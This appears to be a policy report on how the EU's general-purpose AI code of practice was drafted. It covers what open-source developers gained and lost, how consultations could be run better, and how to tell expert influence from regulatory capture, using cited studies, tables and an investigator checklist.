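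The final code gives academics better access to models than to the companies' own evidence about them. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. These promises could make academics less dependent on a company's goodwill, though the company still decides who is qualified. The company sends its full safety report to the AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

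### What open-source developers gained and lost

The exemptions for open-source models come from the Act itself, so the drafters could not change them, but they did adapt some of the code's details to open models. For example, a provider of an open model can warn users in its documentation not to infringe copyright, because it has no contract with them that could prohibit it. Signatories also don't have to protect a model's weights from theft if people can already download a more capable model for free.

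The code is harder to follow for developers of the largest open models. Its safety chapter applies in full to any model that poses systemic risk, but some of the safeguards it suggests, such as filtering users' requests or releasing a model in stages, do not work on copies that users run themselves. This problem comes more from the nature of open weights than from any choice by the drafters, but it still gives developers a reason to keep their best models closed.

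Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta, which release open models, were invited to the provider workshops. The invitees that Corporate Europe Observatory names are all companies, so volunteer maintainers had to make their case in the plenaries, if they had time to attend. A company may care most about the cost of compliance, while a maintainer may want to know which version of a model a documentation form refers to after 40 people have modified the model.

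Not all supporters of openness wanted a weaker code. Open Future, which had signed the 2023 joint paper in favour of open-source exemptions, complained that the third draft did not cover many ways of collecting training data, including downloading pirated books. Under the final copyright chapter, signatories commit to keeping their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, but this may still not cover data that a company obtains in other ways. Pleias, a French company that trains models on openly licensed text, signed the code, so at least one small open-model developer found it manageable.

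### Choices for the next organiser

A future organiser first has to decide whether to meet the groups separately. Joint meetings let a human rights group answer a company's claim immediately, but companies will say less about security in front of competitors. Separate meetings are reasonable for confidential technical questions if every group gets them at the same stage. In the EU's case, one civil society workshop after the first draft would probably have been more useful than several after the third, because the chairs could still have restructured the risk list then. Open-source maintainers should also have a session, at a time that suits people with other jobs.

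Minutes matter more when the groups meet separately. The organiser could publish who attended, what each side asked for and which documents it submitted, within about a week and before the next comment deadline. It can remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker and still publish the request itself, for example "Two companies asked to make discrimination optional". The minutes should also cover bilateral meetings, consultants and any papers that companies send to member states, since Google and Microsoft made their requests that way.

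The AI Act's standards raise the same problem. A civil society organisation complained that CEN and CENELEC do not have to name the people who work on the standards and do not publish minutes (European Ombudsman, *Annual Report 2025*). On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the standards replace parts of the code, participants could lose even the limited view of the drafting that they had in 2025.

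Whether an organisation has enough time to comment depends partly on its money. A large company can divide a draft among ten specialists and answer within the 14 days allowed for the first draft. A writers' association with one person working on the subject cannot, and that person may need to consult members in several languages. Allowing four weeks for each draft, with dates announced in advance, would have added about three and a half weeks in total over the three rounds, and the final text was ten weeks late even without that extra time. Where a legal deadline rules out four-week comment periods, the organiser can mark the 20 most important changes and ask for comments on those first.

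The organiser should also give reasons for each important change. Answering all 336 responses individually would have taken too long, but the chairs could have grouped them into perhaps 40 issues and written a paragraph on each. For discrimination, the chairs would have explained who asked for the move, who opposed it and how they read the Act's definition of systemic risk. That paragraph might have taken an hour to write, and it would have let members of the European Parliament challenge the legal reading while there was time to correct it. It would also have protected the chairs from the suspicion that they had simply given in.

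## Telling expert influence from regulatory capture

People often allege regulatory capture when they suspect that officials have given in to companies, but a rule can match a company's wishes for other reasons. The company may have had the better argument, other groups may have wanted the same thing, or the officials may have already made up their minds. The charge is easy to make because companies lobby on almost every AI rule and eventually get something they asked for.

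### What a charge of capture has to prove

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the term strong capture for cases where regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A review of the book, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, notes that this is a high bar, and few studies have cleared it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) explains that several generations of research mostly found correlations, which do not show that an industry caused a decision.

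Anyone who alleges capture has to identify a public interest, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry's actions caused the move. Each step is difficult in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 different goals that experts said AI regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts agreed little on the rest. The best available benchmark is usually the aim that lawmakers wrote into the statute, because it existed before the dispute began.

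Proving a shift requires a baseline, such as an earlier draft, but that draft may have been the mistaken one. Proving the cause is harder. Officials who weaken a rule because they fear losing investment may be making a bad decision, but it doesn't meet this definition of capture if no company pressed them to make it.

The definition covers weak rules as well as strict ones. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, established companies obtain strict rules that keep competitors out, and most commentators on AI still use "capture" in that sense. Wei and colleagues also include cases where companies lobby for weaker rules or none. Lax enforcement can count too, because a strict law does little for the public if nobody applies it.

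Some recent research uses "capture" more loosely. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles about global AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, count as capture any case in which regulators put an industry's interests before the public's, even if the industry did not cause it. Such research helps investigators decide where to look, but a list of attempts to influence regulation does not show that any of them succeeded.

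Information capture is a narrower idea. The law professor Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 for the advantage that well-funded participants gain by submitting more technical material than others can produce or officials can absorb. Selecting the material can have a similar effect, even if nobody lies. Three officials who receive 4,000 pages from one company will probably read the parts the company highlights in its summary. They may still write a good rule, so information capture can lead to regulatory capture but does not prove it.

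### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table lists the most common answers, and one uncommon answer that matters for information capture.

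| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding laboratories, or promoting professors who already agree |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising helpful uses of AI |
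| Status | 7 | Presenting people who build models as the only real experts |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on one NIST document |

Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. The majority worried that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Two separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company.

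The counts show how often experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the experts could say little about enforcement because hardly any rules for general-purpose AI existed at the time. Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. These figures show whom officials heard most often, but not whether the meetings changed a rule.

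One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a related argument about safety research. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which supports voluntary frameworks, but they also describe the science of evaluation as too young for detailed laws. Arguing against California's SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the second claim as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, while companies continue to call for patience on legislation.

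Both claims can be true. A test may be good enough to make a company cautious but too rough to justify a fine. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail. They study companies' arguments and incentives, not how officials reached particular decisions, so their account is best treated as a hypothesis to test on individual laws.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047 hard, although leading developers had accepted voluntary federal testing. SB 53, the milder law that followed, relies on companies' own frameworks, as one would expect if the industry had captured the process, but it also reflects academics' advice to the governor. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the stricter bill would have served the public better and that lobbying, rather than this advice, led to the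 milder law.

### What companies put in writing

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in public comments. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before deciding. They also ask for information before proposing anything. The file for each proposal or request is called a docket.

The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI dockets from ten federal agencies. After removing copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, they kept 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared how many sources each type of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

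| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | About 10 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | About 9 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | About 9 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | About 7 |
| Business | 1 | About 4 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | About 2 or 3 |

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture. If companies were using comments to overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. Instead, businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did in comments of the same length.

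The evidence from other groups has weaknesses too. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of the cited research, and after adjustment no type of commenter cited them reliably more than another. Self-citation was also common, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of it. Of those 38, thirteen were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An agency should therefore look at how much each organisation relies on its own work, whatever its sector.

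Tran and colleagues found that about 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. They also write at one point that businesses most often refer to their own research, which these figures contradict. When businesses did cite themselves, 64% of the works were preprints, compared with 39% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

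The study's main weakness as a test of information capture is that it compares comments at equal length, whereas Wagner was concerned about volume. If a company submits 60 pages with 40 citations and a university submits 10 pages with 16, the university provides 2.4 times as many citations per page, but the company's comment still takes six times as long to read.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A company that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, and those are the claims an agency finds hardest to check. The researchers excluded every attachment after the first. These might have included technical annexes, although they found that most were duplicates or background material. Companies can also divide the work with their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses. An agency may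 therefore get anecdotes from a company and legal arguments from its association.

The researchers also could not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the dockets had not led to a rule. Studies of other US regulation have had mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

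Dockets also leave out private conversations. In 2026 the Trump administration discussed a working group in which technology executives and officials would examine ways of overseeing AI, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A company with a seat in such a group has less need to write a persuasive public comment. Businesses that submit thin comments may therefore have little influence, or they may have strong influence through another channel.

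### The EU code's discrimination clause

The EU code of practice is a good test of the strict definition because its drafts are public. The third draft made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording, and the final code partly reversed it.

A public interest is fairly easy to identify here because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers effects on fundamental rights, predates the companies' papers. If discrimination by a general-purpose model can be a systemic risk under the Act, which the companies disputed, the third draft of the code moved away from that interest. The shift from the first draft to the final code is smaller, but still present.

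The papers show what the companies did and what they intended, but not that their requests caused the change. If the chairs had moved discrimination in a working draft before the papers arrived, the charge of capture would fail. It would become much stronger if the chairs' notes recorded that the companies might refuse to sign. The notes might also show that independent lawyers had persuaded the chairs that the companies' reading of the Act was correct. The companies would then have got what they wanted because they were right about the law.

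A single clause is also weak evidence of whether a shift happened "consistently or repeatedly". To test that, an investigator would need every important request and its result. Suppose companies asked the chairs to weaken 40 clauses and succeeded with 24, while civil society groups asked to strengthen 40 and succeeded with eight. Success rates of 60% and 20% would justify a closer look, although the companies' requests might have been more modest or better argued. If the rates were 60% and 55%, the discrimination clause would look more like one defeat for groups that often succeeded.

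On the available evidence, the companies tried to influence the clause and may have succeeded, but nobody has proved capture. The organisers and the companies hold the records that could settle the matter, so the lack of proof is a weaker defence of the process than it may seem, and an organiser who publishes no minutes should not benefit from it.

### Companies that ask for regulation

In 2026 several frontier developers called for regulation and slower development. In November, for example, Amodei proposed letting regulators block the release or internal use of a model. Anthropic delayed its own next model at the same time.

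On one reading, the companies are speaking against their own interest and so deserve to be believed. Such a law could delay their products, open their records to officials and expose them to fines. Amodei had opposed prescriptive rules two years earlier, and a company that changes its mind after seeing more capable models and serious incidents may well be sincere.

But a company gives up little by calling for regulation before there is a bill. Even Anthropic's delay did not hurt its share price. A slowdown that binds everyone also hurts a company much less than pausing alone, because its rivals have to slow down too. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

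The opposite reading is that costly rules protect large companies from smaller and open-source rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. A few large firms gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while its costs are spread so widely that few people organise against it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company can gain this advantage by getting its existing practices written into law, which costs it little and forces competitors to pay for the same things.

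A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Some rules could hurt open-source developers even if compliance were free. For example, a developer cannot meet a duty to withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

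There are several reasons to doubt that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades, though they have often made good use of existing ones. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps most rivals out. Another argued that AI developers had no reason to seek such protection because their products were not yet commercially successful. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic is a listed company.

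Exemptions can also remove much of the advantage. California requires only companies with revenue above $500 million to follow their published frameworks. For a company at that threshold, the $20 million would be 4% of revenue, and the start-up would pay nothing. The large companies disagree among themselves too. Microsoft and Meta signed the July letter against undue limits on open-weight models, so a rule designed to hurt open models would hurt some of the industry's largest companies.

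Dickinson would instead rely mainly on general law, such as the laws on contracts, fraud and compensation for harm. This avoids rules written to suit one company, but compensation comes too late for the catastrophes the developers say they want to prevent. A lack of specific rules can also suit large companies, and most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared that outcome more than excessive regulation.

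A third explanation, which fits the facts at least as well, is that a company may want to slow down but not alone, much as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. Such a company would ask for rules that bind everyone, as would one that wanted to burden its rivals, so the public statements are weak evidence for either motive.

Companies' positions on details are more informative. A developer that mainly wants safety should accept an exemption for small firms whose models have no dangerous abilities, while one that wants protection from competition has a reason to oppose it. It also matters whether a company supports the clauses that would burden it most, such as outside access to its internal models, once they appear in a bill.

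Under the strict definition, a call for regulation is not capture until it helps produce a rule that harms the public. A rule might burden small rivals and still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Legislators can make the proposal hard to misuse without knowing the companies' motives. They can base duties on a model's tested abilities, pay for small developers' tests and let a public body set the thresholds.

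### A checklist for investigators

Each sign below is a reason to request a particular record, not proof of capture. The last column gives a finding that would weaken the suspicion. Checking personal ties requires the declarations and recusal records that conflict-of-interest rules should already provide.

| Sign | Record needed | Finding that would weaken the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The rule departs from the law's stated aim | The statute and every draft, with dates | The earlier draft had misread the statute |
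| A change follows a company's request | The request, working drafts from before and after it, and meeting notes | The drafters had already made the change |
| Several submissions use the same wording | Authorship, funding and membership of the groups involved | Independent groups gave different reasons for the same request |
| One side wins far more often | A full list of requests, results and reasons | The winning requests were smaller or better supported |
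| Officials rely on one company's data | The source of each main figure, and any requests for data that the company refused | Outsiders repeated the results |
| One participant submits far more material than the rest | Page counts, staff reading time and any summaries that consultants wrote | Officials read all sides' main evidence and answered it |
| A company supports a rule in public | Its private lobbying papers and proposed amendments | It also supported the clauses that would cost it most |
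| A rule burdens small or open-source developers most | Cost estimates by company size, and each company's position on exemptions | The supporters accepted exemptions for low-risk models |
| Authorities rarely enforce a rule | Complaints, investigations and reasons for closing them | The authority lacked staff or legal powers for reasons unrelated to lobbying |
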